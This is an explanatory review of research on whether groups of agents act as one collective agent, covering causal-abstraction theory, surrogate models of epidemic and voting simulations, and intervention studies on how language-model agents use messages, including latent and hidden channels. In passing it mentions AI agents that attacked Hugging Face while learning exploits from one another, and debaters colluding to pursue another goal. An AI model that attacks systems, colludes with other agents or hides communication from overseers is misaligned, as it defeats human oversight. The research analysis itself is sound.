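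The answer changes under first-mover rationality, where each agent chooses as if the others will respond to its choice with best responses of their own. To do this, each agent needs beliefs about which other parts of the system are agents and what they want. The first agent expects the second to match its choice, which gives a payoff of 1 if both pick 0 and 2 if both pick 1, so it picks 1. The second agent reasons the same way, so the only outcome left is that both pick 1, which is also what a single agent would choose.

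The agents' goals are the same in both cases. Jørgensen and colleagues think that alternative notions of rationality may be especially relevant to AI agents, which can interact with copies of themselves or access one another's parameters.

First-mover agents can still fail to coordinate when two outcomes are equally good. If matching on 0 also had a payoff of 2, each agent could rationally pick either number, so the first might pick 0 and the second 1, for a payoff of 0. A single agent choosing both numbers would never pick that pair. The paper's claim that first-mover agents form a strong abstraction therefore holds only if they break ties compatibly. Two copies of one model might do this without communicating, as long as they don't choose at random.

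Intervening on one member shows another difference. Suppose someone openly fixes the first agent's choice at 0. A second agent that plays best responses will also pick 0, and the pair will earn 1. A second agent that reasons as a first mover and still believes its partner will respond to it will pick 1, and the pair will earn nothing. The agents that looked more like a single agent therefore do worse when one member's choice is fixed. The abstraction doesn't cover this intervention, because the intervention sets only one of the two strategies in the cluster.

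### Ruling out a collective agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also offer a first theorem about when agency can't emerge at a higher level, which they number Proposition 16. It uses the idea of an independent mechanism, one that takes the same value in every context. An agent's strategy is independent in this sense if the agent would follow it however the rest of the system worked. Given a strong mechanized abstraction, the proposition states that a high-level mechanism is not a non-trivial agent if two assumptions hold:

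- The state map never merges different values of the variables that directly affect the one this mechanism controls.
- Every low-level mechanism in its cluster is independent.

The idea behind the proof is that a group can't adapt if none of its members do. Take any two high-level contexts. Because the abstraction is strong, each corresponds to some low-level intervention on the rest of the system. The members follow the same strategies after both interventions, so they respond to the same observations in the same way. The consistency condition then implies that the high-level mechanism doesn't vary with the context either.

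The first assumption matters because merging observations can make a fixed rule look adaptive. In the earlier example, the decider approves work when two reviewers' scores add up to at least 3, and the high-level model records only whether each score is 2. Suppose the first reviewer always sends a 2, while the second sends a 1 90% of the time and a 0 otherwise. The decider then approves 90% of the work. If the second reviewer switches to sending a 1 only 10% of the time, the decider approves 10%. The high-level model records (yes, no) in both cases, so it has to represent the decider as having changed its strategy, even though the decider's rule stayed the same.

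The second assumption restricts the proposition to groups in which no member would adapt. If even one would, the proposition doesn't apply, and the group may or may not be an agent. Many AI systems seem to meet this condition, since developers usually fix a model's weights after training. For this reason, Kenton and colleagues generally don't count a trained policy as an agent. They do count the training process as an agent, because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy.

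A language model with fixed weights can still behave differently when it reads that its situation has changed. Whether that violates the assumption depends on how the analyst draws the causal model. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) criticises Kenton and colleagues for not defining what makes a variable a mechanism. An analyst can write essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent in only one of the two versions.

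In the previous section's example of a notice about a password filter, the proposition's second assumption holds if the notice is part of agent B's input, because B then has one fixed strategy that specifies what to do with and without the filter. The assumption fails if the filter is part of the context, because B then has a different strategy in each case.

The proposition appears to need a further assumption. Suppose the actor in the earlier example takes the critic's values as input and always picks the action with the higher value. This rule is the same in every context, so the actor's mechanism is independent. If the high-level model drops the critic, nothing in that model directly affects the actor's choice, so the state map has no values to merge. Both assumptions therefore hold. But the critic still tracks the environment, so when someone swaps the reward probabilities, the high-level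 actor switches from action 1 to action 0. This makes it a non-trivial agent, which contradicts the proposition.

The proof fails at the step from fixed strategies to fixed responses, because the actor also responds to something the high-level model leaves out. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar effect in general terms. If a model omits a decision, their method will label the variables that directly depend on it as decisions. A natural repair is to require that everything the members observe be among the variables that directly affect the group's choice in the high-level model.

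This requirement would be hard to meet for agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. Their weights may have been fixed, but they learned from one another through the message board. To use the repaired proposition to show that they weren't a collective agent, an analyst would need a high-level model that included every message they read and kept different messages distinct. Such a model would be of little use as a summary. The result also wouldn't show that the group was safe. If each agent had a fixed rule to attack whenever an exploit appeared on the board, the group would attack without being an agent in this sense.

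### Proposals for language-model agents

Jørgensen and colleagues haven't tried the theory on language models. The paper's only experiment simulates countries whose citizens vote on pollution levels. In an appendix, they suggest applications to language-model agents as starting points for later research.

One of these is debate, a safety method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. Debate depends on the debaters being real opponents. If they colluded, they could form a collective agent with some other goal. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like Proposition 16 could help rule this out. Proposition 16 itself doesn't rule it out during training, because debaters adapt to the judge and to each other as they learn to win.

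They also propose looking for collective goals wherever language-model agents interact through messages, shared memory or a shared environment. Existing measures of how goal-directed a single language model is could help. A direct test would be to change what the environment rewards, let the agents adapt, and see whether the group does what one agent with the proposed goal would do. Several goals may fit the results equally well because, as they note, behaviour generally doesn't identify a unique reward function.

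Such a test compares strategies after the agents have settled on them. Agents that learn at the same time may never settle, and according to the paper, some learning algorithms cycle through strategies instead. Real agents will also fall short of exact best responses. A looser rationality relation can allow for this, but the more strategies it accepts, the easier the test is to pass and the weaker the evidence that the group can be described as one agent.

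*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) uses information theory to measure group-level synergy among language-model agents. It reports that effective groups combine shared objectives with complementary contributions from their members, but the results come from a single task. Synergy also doesn't establish that a group has a collective goal in the sense used here. That would require evidence of how the group adapts when the consequences of its actions change.

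### Behaviour, intentions and group states

Many philosophers require more of a group agent than predictable behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013) surveys the ways minds can be directed together at the same object or goal. One of these is shared intention, as when people raise a child or campaign for a party together. Michael Bratman and other philosophers explain acting together through shared intentions. Jørgensen and colleagues contrast their approach with such accounts, which often require participants to form mental models of one another.

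On Christian List and Philip Pettit's account, as Jørgensen and colleagues summarise it, a group is an agent if it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and the capacity to process both, even if its members share no beliefs or desires. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), List and Pettit want to show that group agents are unified and rational "over and above their individual members". They think we must consider a group's own attitudes to judge what it is responsible for.

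These accounts can disagree with the behavioural one in both directions. The actor and the critic act as one reward-seeking agent, though neither needs a model of the other's mind or an intention to obtain reward together. List and Pettit might count the critic's values as a state that represents the world, but the abstraction drops those values and still predicts the system's choices. Conversely, the two agents with a shared payoff could both intend to earn as much as possible together, and each know that the other intends it, but still both pick 0. They would share an intention without behaving as a single best-responding agent.

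Another formal theory uses the members' own interests as the criterion. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), each agent has beliefs, given as probabilities for the possible outcomes, and a welfare function that records its preferences. A rule called logarithmic pooling combines the agents' probabilities into one distribution. The group qualifies as one agent if no member's expected welfare is lower under the combined distribution than under its own. This condition doesn't test whether treating the members as one agent would predict how they respond to an intervention.

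Jørgensen and colleagues call their approach behavioural, or "black-box", and say that it doesn't capture everything philosophers mean by agency. In *Explaining collective agency*, Fabian Corver objects to treating collectives as black boxes. He accepts that we can interpret an organised group as having beliefs and intentions, but argues that explaining its behaviour properly also requires looking at its members.

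Two teams might respond identically whenever their task or rewards change, even though one follows a leader and the other votes. Removing the leader could stop the first team from functioning, while removing one voter could barely affect the second. In causal abstraction, a high-level model that represents each team as one agent can't predict this difference, because it doesn't cover interventions on individual members.

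## Can a simplified model be learned from simulations?

In the examples so far, someone who already understood the detailed model wrote the high-level one by hand. This is hard for an agent-based model, a simulation that works out what each of many agents does at every step. Researchers use such models to study epidemics and housing markets, but the models can be slow to run and hard to interpret, so researchers often train a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the simulator. A surrogate fitted only to the simulator's ordinary output may respond to a new policy quite differently from the simulator.

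Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-Based Simulators*, instead train surrogates to minimise abstraction error. In the 2024 version, *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Complex Simulation Models*, they add a second simulation and check whether the surrogates rank policies correctly.

### Training the model and the intervention map together

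The high-level model *H* and the intervention map ω both have adjustable parameters, and one training process fits them together. The loss is the average abstraction error over interventions *i* that come from a chosen distribution η:

loss(*H*, ω) = average over *i* of *D*(τ(*L*(*i*)), *H*(ω(*i*)))

As before, *L*(*i*) is the distribution of low-level states after intervention *i*, and τ is the state map. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one distribution *Q* approximates another, *P*:

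*D*(*P*, *Q*) = Σ *P*(*y*) log(*P*(*y*) / *Q*(*y*))

Nobody can write down *P* for a complicated simulator. But the part of the sum that contains log *P*(*y*) doesn't depend on *H* or ω, so training can ignore it. What remains is the average of −log *Q*(*y*) over results *y* from the simulator, which is small when the surrogate gives those results high probability. The procedure therefore only needs samples:

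1. Draw an intervention from η.
2. Run the simulator under that intervention.
3. Translate the result with τ and store it with the intervention.
4. After enough runs, adjust *H* and ω to make the stored results more probable.

The modeller has to choose τ and η by hand. Dyer and colleagues argue that policymakers usually know which totals they care about, so τ is easy to write down. For a simulation of flood risk, τ might count the households that buy insurance, protect their property, do both or do neither. η specifies which interventions matter and how much, since errors on common interventions add more to the loss than errors on rare ones.

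### An epidemic on a grid

In the main experiment, each cell of a square grid holds one agent, which is susceptible, infected or recovered. A susceptible agent with *k* infected neighbours, out of a possible four, becomes infected with probability 1 − (1 − α)*ᵏ*. For example, if α is 0.2 and two neighbours are infected, the probability is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Infected agents recover with probability β at each step, and recovered agents become susceptible again with probability γ.

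The state map counts how many agents are in each condition and discards their positions, which affect what happens next. If everyone else is susceptible, two infected agents side by side have six neighbours they could infect, while two far apart have eight. With α at 0.1, the expected number of new infections is 0.6 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, though the counts are the same. A rule that predicts the next counts from the current ones therefore can't be right for both arrangements.

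Dyer and colleagues compare three kinds of surrogate. The simplest uses the classical epidemic equations, which assume that everyone mixes with everyone else, so new infections are proportional to the number of susceptible people times the number infected. The second passes the output of these equations through a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time. The third uses only a recurrent network.

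Every intervention sets α, β, γ and the share of agents infected at the start. Some also impose a lockdown, which sets α to 0 for five steps, beginning between steps 5 and 10. The intervention map copies the starting share and the lockdown date, so only the translation of the three rates has to be learned. The rates need translating because an infection rate between neighbours on a grid doesn't mean the same thing in equations where everyone mixes.

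The researchers trained each surrogate on 1,000 simulator runs, using either a mix of runs with and without lockdowns or only runs without them. The table shows the median error over five repeats. The mixed tests contain runs with and without lockdowns.

| Surrogate | Mixed tests, trained with lockdowns | Mixed tests, trained without | No-lockdown tests, trained with lockdowns | No-lockdown tests, trained without |
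|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations only | 0.815 | 2.239 | 1.842 | 0.436 |
| Equations and network | 0.335 | 1.847 | 0.359 | 0.252 |
| Network only | 0.348 | 4.944 | 0.413 | 0.295 |

On the mixed tests, the best surrogate's error was 5.5 times higher when its training left out lockdowns. Its error on lockdown runs alone was probably higher still, since it did well on the others. The ratios are safer to interpret than the absolute figures because two of the reported errors are above 2, which is impossible under the preprint's formula (a squared difference in counts divided by the square of the population).

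On tests without lockdowns, the order reversed, and training with lockdowns made every surrogate worse. Dyer and colleagues call this drop in accuracy minor. That is fair for the two surrogates with networks, whose errors rose by about 40%, but the error of the surrogate that uses only the equations more than quadrupled. Training can adjust only that surrogate's intervention map, which has to use the same translated rates with or without a lockdown. The surrogate seems to have fitted the lockdown runs at the expense of the others.

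The paper's labels for the two kinds of training, "interventional" and "observational", make the comparison sound broader than it is. According to a footnote in the preprint, both are interventional, because both set the rates and the starting share from outside. The experiment shows the value of training on the policies one wants to predict, but not how well the surrogates would handle a lockdown that only halves α or one that begins at step 20.

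### A lockdown that appears to spread the disease

In one example, the simulator runs with a lockdown at step 7, and infections fall. The surrogate that combines equations and network, trained with lockdowns, also predicts a fall. The same surrogate trained without lockdowns predicts that infections will temporarily increase, then return to roughly the level they would have reached without the lockdown.

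The increase must come from the network, which takes the equations' output as its input. The equations can't produce it, because with α at 0 they contain no new infections and the number infected can only go down. In training, the rates never changed during a run, so the network had never received a sequence with a sudden drop in transmission. It applied to this sequence a correction it had learned that worked for ordinary epidemics.

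A policymaker may not need exact numbers as long as the surrogate ranks the options correctly. In the simulator, any lockdown leads to fewer infections than none. In all five repeats, the network-only surrogate trained without lockdowns failed to rank "no lockdown" as the worst option, and in one of them it ranked it as the best. Among the surrogates trained with lockdowns, none ranked "no lockdown" as the best, and only the equations-only version failed to rank it as the worst, in two of its five repeats. Dyer and colleagues suggest that future work could use the ranking as a benchmark.

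Their second simulation has grass, sheep and wolves, and the policy is to introduce bears at a chosen time. Training on this policy again reduced error on tests that included it, by half for the network-only surrogate but by only a fifth for the one that combines a network with textbook equations. The network-only surrogate also did best this time, so adding the equations doesn't always help.

The surrogates run about three times as fast as the simulators. If a surrogate needs 1,000 simulator runs for training, it starts to save time only after about 1,500 uses, even if the training itself takes no time. With a slower simulator, each use could save much more time, but the 1,000 runs would also take longer. For the agents that attacked Hugging Face, this approach would mean re-running the whole group under many different interventions, and METR couldn't re-run it even once.

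### Countries as single agents

Jørgensen and colleagues apply the same approach in a voting experiment in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. Unlike the agents on the grid, which follow fixed rules, the voters respond to one another's strategies. The experiment simulates 1,000 citizens split among five countries of 99 to 412 citizens each. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution, with diminishing returns, and are harmed by total world pollution. The interventions reduce how much citizens gain from pollution, as a tax or a campaign might.

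The low-level outcome is a Nash equilibrium among all the citizens. The high-level model has only five agents, the countries, each with a utility function of the same form as a citizen's. If *q* is a country's pollution and *Q* the world total, the country's best response is

*q* = *a*/2 − *dQ*

where *a* reflects how much the country values its own pollution and *d* how much it minds the total, both relative to how quickly its returns diminish.

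One observed outcome gives one equation per country, which isn't enough to find both *a* and *d*. The researchers therefore assume that the interventions change only *a*. They first estimate each country's *d* by changing preferences in the other countries and fitting a line to how its pollution varies with the total. Then they train a neural network to turn the changes in all 1,000 citizens' preferences into the five values of *a*. The loss is the squared difference between the pollution levels in the two models, summed over countries and 1,000 sampled interventions. In this study, training fits only ω and a few constants, and the form of the high-level model stays fixed.

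They tried three voting systems:

- In Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences truthfully, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility for its citizens.
- In median voting, the country chooses the median of the levels its citizens want.
- Under a random dictator, one citizen drawn at random in each country decides.

The baseline always predicts the outcome without any intervention. Errors are absolute differences on 500 new interventions, added up over the five countries.

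| Voting system | Change in error | Error of the baseline | Error of the country model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | −95.0% | 1.254 | 0.062 |
| Median | −88.6% | 1.248 | 0.142 |
| Random dictator | +9.3% | 4.645 | 5.077 |

The first result was certain to be good if the training worked, because adding up citizens' utilities gives a function of the form assumed for countries. This makes the high-level model an exact abstraction by construction, so the only error comes from estimating it.

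Median voting is more informative because the country model is not guaranteed to fit. It might fit because, in any given situation, a country does what its median citizen wants, so it behaves like one agent as long as the same citizen remains the median. Interventions can change which citizen is the median, and the country's apparent preferences then change too.

Still, the low error is weaker evidence of collective agency than it looks. Setting *a* = 2(*q* + *dQ*) makes the formula reproduce any pollution levels exactly. A flexible enough network could therefore fit any predictable relationship between the interventions and pollution, including one in which the countries pursue no goal. The baseline is also easy to beat, since it assumes that interventions have no effect. A stricter test would let each country's *a* depend only on its own citizens, then change preferences abroad and check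 whether the country responds as the formula predicts. The step that estimates *d* uses responses of this kind, but the network can adjust *a* afterwards using information about every country.

### What the random dictator shows

The paper's abstract presents these experiments as measuring how far each voting system turns citizens into a collective agent. On that reading, a country with a random dictator isn't a collective agent. But the high-level model makes a single prediction for each intervention, while the outcome depends on a lottery the model leaves out.

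Suppose half of a country's citizens want a pollution level of 6 and the other half want 14, and a tax lowers these to 5 and 13. A model that captures the tax's effect perfectly will predict the new average, 9, and will be wrong by 4 whoever becomes dictator. The baseline, which assumes that the tax does nothing, will predict the old average, 10. It will be wrong by 5 half the time and by 3 the other half, which is also 4 on average, so by this measure the model is no better than the baseline.

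The actual figures suggest that something similar happened. The baseline's error was about 1.25 under the other two systems, which roughly indicates how much the interventions change pollution. Under a random dictator it was 4.645, so most of the variation probably came from the random choice of dictator. The network has about 260,000 weights and trained on only 1,000 runs, so it could easily have fitted chance patterns in who was chosen. That would explain why it did worse than the baseline, rather than just no better.

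The lottery makes a country's pollution and the world total rise and fall together, which would bias the estimate of *d*. To avoid this, Jørgensen and colleagues used the average of the citizens' own values instead. They say the result shows how difficult it is to learn an intervention map for this system.

Whether there is a collective agent depends on whether one considers a single run or many. In a single run, each country does exactly what its dictator wants, so a model that gives each country its dictator's preferences would be exact. Over many runs, no single agent with a utility function of this form would behave like the country, because such an agent has only one best level in each situation and would never switch between 6 and 14. A high-level model could match the whole distribution of outcomes by drawing each country's preferences at random from its citizens', but it would then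 describe a different agent in each run. The failed fit doesn't help decide between these descriptions. Comparing distributions of outcomes, as Dyer and colleagues do, would be a better test.

### Learning the state map as well

Both studies fixed τ in advance. If τ is trained along with everything else, it can reach an abstraction error of zero by mapping every low-level state to the same high-level state. Minimizing the error favors discarding information, so training needs some other requirement to keep the high-level model useful.

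One solution is to choose the outcome to be explained and learn the rest from simulations that include interventions. *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* (Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve, 2024) does this by reducing a complex model to a few causal factors that explain the outcome. The paper proves that the data can determine these factors when the variables are continuous and the interventions shift their values instead of fixing them. It tests the method on toy and mechanical systems. According to Dyer and colleagues, the method assumes linear functions and Gaussian noise, considers the outcome only at a fixed time, and becomes impractical for large models.

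More general work on learning abstractions includes *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (2025) and *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026). It isn't clear that anyone has learned a useful state map for a simulator of many interacting agents. Anyone who did would also have to show that the simplified model's fit didn't come from a contrived map, as it can with a single neural network. Méloux and colleagues warn that their own error measure doesn't prevent such maps. They list three precautions that help but don't solve the problem: giving each high-level variable its own low-level variables, testing the variables left out, and intervening on several variables at once.

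### What a low average error leaves open

A low average error can hide a large error on one particular intervention. Dyer and colleagues prove that if the average is exactly zero, the surrogate is exact for every intervention on a finite list, provided that η gives each a positive probability. Above zero, the average only limits how common large errors can be:

share of interventions with a divergence of at least ε ≤ average divergence / ε

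If the average divergence is 0.01, at most 1% of interventions can have a divergence of 1 or more, but the average doesn't show which ones.

Even this limit can't be computed in practice, because the average divergence depends on the simulator's own probabilities. Dyer and colleagues replace it with the average of −log *Q*(*y*), which they can estimate from samples. This quantity is always at least as large as the average divergence because it also includes the simulator's randomness. It was about 1,990 for the best surrogate in the epidemic study, so the resulting limit cannot rule out any divergence below 1,990. Even a divergence of 10 means that the surrogate typically makes the simulator's results about 22,000 times less likely than the simulator does, so the guarantee, though correct, does not show that this surrogate is accurate.

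The limit also applies only to interventions drawn at random from η, and policymakers don't choose at random. If an official tries every lockdown date in the surrogate and picks the one with the fewest predicted infections, the search will favour dates for which the surrogate underestimates infections, so the error for the chosen date may be well above average.

The voting study has similar gaps. Its sampled interventions vary citizens' preferences around a national average, but a tax might affect only a small group. Under median voting, such a tax has no effect on the country's choice if the group already wants less pollution than the median citizen, but it can change the choice if the group is just above the median. Training would almost never include interventions like these, so the low error is little evidence about them.

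Adding more random tests is a slow way to find rare errors in an explanation. Méloux and colleagues built networks that rank the items in a sequence and tested an explanation that was wrong only when the first item was the smallest, which happens in one of every *n* sequences of length *n*. The number of tests needed to detect the error reliably grew in proportion to *n*, and the networks' internal complexity made little difference. By the same reasoning, 1,000 random tests would miss an error that affects one intervention in 10,000 about 90% of the time.

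They propose studying how to choose each test based on earlier results. When the simulator is still available, one can also use the surrogate to narrow down the options, then run the simulator several times on the few that look best. If the surrogate is only three times faster than the simulator, there is little reason to skip this check.

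## What do interventions on language-model agents show?

Researchers who intervene on language-model agents have mostly tested narrow effects, for example whether one message, or one component of an agent's activations, changes what happens next. The surrogates in the previous section had to predict how a whole population would respond to a policy. Many of the measures used in the language-model studies come from work around 2019 on agents that learn to communicate through reinforcement learning.

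### Signalling, listening and influence

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) splits communication into two requirements. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages are statistically related to what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if some message from another agent would change its expected behaviour relative to an empty message. An agent can signal to a partner that ignores it or react to messages that carry no information.

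The distinction matters because trained agents sometimes signal without affecting each other. Lowe and colleagues trained agents to play simple two-player games with a message channel, and found a case where an agent's messages predicted its own next action but had no effect on the other agent. Anyone who read the messages alongside the actions would have thought the agents were announcing their moves. The signalling was a by-product of the task and of how the agents' networks were built. Most measures in use at the time would have missed the lack of effect, because they measured only signalling.

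A common choice was the mutual information between messages *m* and actions *a*:

*I* = Σ *p*(*m*, *a*) log [*p*(*m*, *a*) / (*p*(*m*) *p*(*a*))]

*I* is zero when messages and actions are independent. It measures signalling when calculated with the sender's own actions, and is meant to measure listening when calculated with the receiver's. But it can miss listening when data from different situations are pooled. Suppose the receiver does best by copying the sender's announced move in half of the games and doing the opposite in the others. If it plays this way, each action follows each message equally often over all the games, so *I* is zero even though the message determines the receiver's action in every game.

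Lowe and colleagues' alternative, the causal influence of communication, relies on intervention. In each situation, the experimenter tries every possible message, reads the probability of each action from the receiver's policy, and calculates the mutual information between message and action. The experimenter then averages the results over situations. In the example, this gives log 2, or about 0.69, if the sender announces each move equally often.

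Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed a closely related measure, which scores a single message or action:

influence of *m* = Σ *p*(*a* | *m*) log [*p*(*a* | *m*) / *p*(*a*)]

Here *p*(*a*) is the receiver's probability of action *a*, averaged over everything the sender might have sent in that situation. In the password example, agent B logs in whenever A posts and 3 times out of 10 otherwise. If A posts in half of all runs, B logs in 65% of the time overall. Posting then has an influence of log(1/0.65), or 0.43, and not posting has an influence of 0.25. Their average, 0.34, is the mutual information.

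Jaques and colleagues used this measure as a training reward. In one game, an agent rewarded for influencing others learned to move only when it was chasing an apple. A nearby agent that saw it move could therefore infer that an apple was present outside its own view.

Both measures depend on the sender's habits as well as the receiver's. The average influence falls from 0.34 to 0.04 if A posts in 99% of runs, and to zero if A always posts, even though B would respond to a missing post exactly as before. The 2020 survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* describes high causal influence as both necessary and sufficient for positive listening. This example suggests that it isn't necessary, because B's behaviour would still change if A's message were empty, which meets Lowe and colleagues' definition of listening.

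### Separating content from presence

A language-model agent could send too many different messages to test them all, so experimenters have to choose a few replacement messages. Their choice determines what they can learn.

In July 2026, Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, examined systems in which agents send each other internal numbers instead of text. The system they tested passes on the sender's key-value cache, the stored results that a transformer's attention layers reuse when it processes later tokens. Such a message can hold more information than a sentence, but this doesn't mean that the receiver uses it. Zhang and Emu kept the receiver's prompt, weights and decoding procedure fixed and compared four settings:

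- no message;
- the sender's message about the current question;
- the sender's message about a different question from the same test, of roughly the same length;
- a message about the current question that the receiver generated for itself, with the same amount of computation.

The third setting separates the effect of having any message from the effect of having the right one. If *U* is the receiver's accuracy in each setting, then

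*U*(current) − *U*(none) = [*U*(other) − *U*(none)] + [*U*(current) − *U*(other)]

The experiments tested two sizes of Qwen3 (4 and 8 billion parameters) on school arithmetic (GSM8K), science questions (ARC-Challenge) and competition mathematics (MATH-500). The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points.

| Test and model | Total effect of the message | Effect of a message about another question | Further effect of the right content |
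|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4B | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, 8B | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| ARC-Challenge, 4B | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, 8B | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| MATH-500, 4B | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, 8B | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

On MATH-500, messages raised the smaller model's accuracy by 15 points, but messages about a different problem produced more than half of that gain. On GSM8K, messages had little total effect on the smaller model because two larger effects nearly cancelled. A message about the wrong question lowered its accuracy by 6.17 points, and replacing it with a message about the right question raised accuracy by 5.17 points. An experimenter who compared only these two kinds of message would conclude that the content helps, but would miss that the receiver did about as well with no message.

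Giving the receiver its own message in place of the sender's tests whether another agent is needed. On MATH-500, the larger model did 10 points better with the sender's message than with its own. The figures imply that it also did about 8 points better with a sender's message about a different problem than with its own message about the problem it was solving. This suggests that most of the sender's advantage doesn't come from what it worked out about the problem. The result is uncertain, because the comparison uses 40 problems with one run of each, so 10 points is a net difference of four answers.

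Zhang and Emu also measured how far each replacement changed the receiver's probabilities for its first token. This measure is close to the older ones, which consider only the next action, but it predicted accuracy poorly. On MATH-500, messages improved accuracy even in runs where these probabilities barely changed, which isn't surprising when an answer can be 2,048 tokens long. Their audit tests the influence of one channel but doesn't propose a high-level model of what the messages represent or how the receiver uses them.

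Experiments on text messages need similar controls. In the frozen-history replays, Lorè and colleagues also changed which agent the prompt named as the author of the current message. When the prompt attributed the Qwen agent's own message to its partner, the message lowered expected switching by 13.1 points, about as much as the partner's real message did (12.9). When the prompt attributed the partner's message to the agent itself, the message lowered expected switching by only 4.4 points. The attribution therefore mattered more than which agent had written the words, perhaps because two copies of Qwen in the same game write similar things.

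Unrelated text about the colour of the sky lowered Qwen's expected switching by 7.4 points when the prompt didn't attribute it to anyone. In Falcon, this text did about as much as the partner's real message. To see what sort of effect a message has, Lorè and colleagues split expected switching into two parts. If *p* and *p*′ are the probabilities of choosing A in two successive rounds, then

expected switching = (*p*′ − *p*)² + [*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*′(1 − *p*′)]

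The squared term measures how far the agent's preference moves between rounds, and the bracket measures how undecided the agent is within each round. The unrelated text's effect came almost entirely from making Qwen more decided. The partner's message also made Qwen more decided, but steadier preferences between rounds accounted for 4.2 points of its reduction, compared with 1.0 point for the unrelated text.

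A statement that seems to add no information can also change how a whole group behaves. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) added descriptions of the agents' relationships to their standing instructions and reran entire simulations. This estimates the effect of one edit to the agents' policies. In one simulation, agents share a fishery for up to 12 months and can destroy it by taking too much. They managed it clearly better with positive relationships than with negative ones in 10 of 12 combinations of model and relationship type. Whether positive relationships also led to better management than no description depended on the model. Telling agents that all their relationships were neutral produced different results from not mentioning relationships, so the relationship variable needs separate values for "neutral"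 and "not mentioned".

### Swapping what a message means

These controls can show that content matters but not what the content is. *What You Can't See Is What You Learn* (Marincat, August 2026) went further by applying interchange interventions to messages in a task where the experimenter knew what each message should carry.

Four copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, work as a relay and share the same trained additions. The first copy reads a starting number. Each of the others either applies an operation, described in ordinary words, to the number it receives or passes the number on. Numbers wrap around after 16, so 17 becomes 0. The copies communicate only through packets of two vectors with 896 numbers each. With three operations *f*, *g* and *h*, the high-level model is

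*v*₁ = starting number

*v*₂ = *f*(*v*₁)

*v*₃ = *g*(*v*₂)

answer = *h*(*v*₃)

Suppose the starting number is 4 and the operations are "add 5", "double" and "add 3". The packets should carry 4, 9 and 1 (because 18 wraps around to 1), and the answer should be 4. The experimenter can replace the second packet with one from another run. If the other run had also reached 9, perhaps as 7 + 2, the answer should still be 4. If the other run had reached 12, the next number should be 24 − 17 = 7 and the answer should be 10.

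Swapping packets that carry the same number tests whether the state map discards too much information. The high-level model treats all packets that carry a 9 as equivalent, whatever starting number and operation produced them. As with the reviewers' scores of 0 and 1, this is harmless only if nothing later in the system depends on how those packets differ.

Marincat trained ten pairs of relays. In each pair, every copy in one relay could read only its own instruction, while those in the other could read all the instructions. All ten relays with the restricted view learned to handle new sequences of operations. Nine of the ten with the full view memorised training sequences and stayed near chance on new ones, but the tenth reached 84% on new sequences of three operations. The table compares this relay with the six restricted relays that Marincat chose for closer study. The rows for replaced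 packets cover only runs that the relay had answered correctly before the replacement.

| | Six relays with restricted view | Successful relay with full view |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before any replacement | 53–89% | 86% |
| Same number: answer still correct | 94–100% | 12–25% |
| Different number: predicted new answer | 74–100% | 15–26% |
| Packet deleted or replaced with noise: answer still correct | at most 11% | at most 7% |

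Swapping packets between runs distinguishes the two kinds of relay, but deleting packets doesn't, because both kinds need them. In the relay with the full view, a packet from a different run usually makes the answer wrong, even if it should carry the same number as the packet it replaces. The packets therefore aren't interchangeable records of the running number, so the high-level model isn't faithful to this relay, even though the relay solves the task and depends on its messages.

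The model is much closer to faithful for the six restricted relays. Packets from these relays also kept their effect when Marincat moved them into questions with new wording and new operations, as long as the remaining copies only had to pass the packets on. But the tests leave out every run that the relay got wrong, which is nearly half the runs for the weakest relay. Only the strongest relay passed all the thresholds set in advance for these tests, and Marincat uses the phrase "exact causal abstraction" only for that relay. A classifier that read the packets also contributed to the loss in the first half of training, which may have encouraged packets that are easy to interpret.

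The comparison between restricted and full views is less conclusive. When the other instructions are hidden, each copy also learns which instruction is its own, so Marincat can't say which of these changes made the difference. The main experiment also failed its preregistered criteria, because the restricted relays' median accuracy on three operations was 69.88%, below the 70% threshold.

Marincat's study comes closer to testing a full high-level causal model than Zhang and Emu's audit or Lorè and colleagues' replays. Its causal model has a variable for every packet and a rule for every operation, and Marincat compared the predicted and actual results of swaps at each link in the relay. However, the test covered only the messages. Marincat didn't look for the running number inside the copies, so the study doesn't show how any of them computes the next number.

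In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, also from 2026, the experimenters changed facts as well as messages. They kept the language models fixed and trained a small adapter to turn one agent's internal state into four vectors of 128 numbers for the other agent to use. For the table's wrong-message column, they took each message from another example, choosing one with a different answer wherever possible.

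| Task and model | No message | Right message | Wrong message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of two to four facts, Tiny-A2D | 8.6% | 72.9% | 9.3% |
| Looking up a code, Dream-7B | 9.8% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Science questions, Dream-7B | 72.6% | 80.8% | 46.8% |

In the chain task, changing a fact known only to the sender changed the receiver's answer 89.4% of the time, and the receiver gave the newly correct answer 72.9% of the time. Replacing the message with zeros, random numbers, or the receiver's own message left accuracy near chance.

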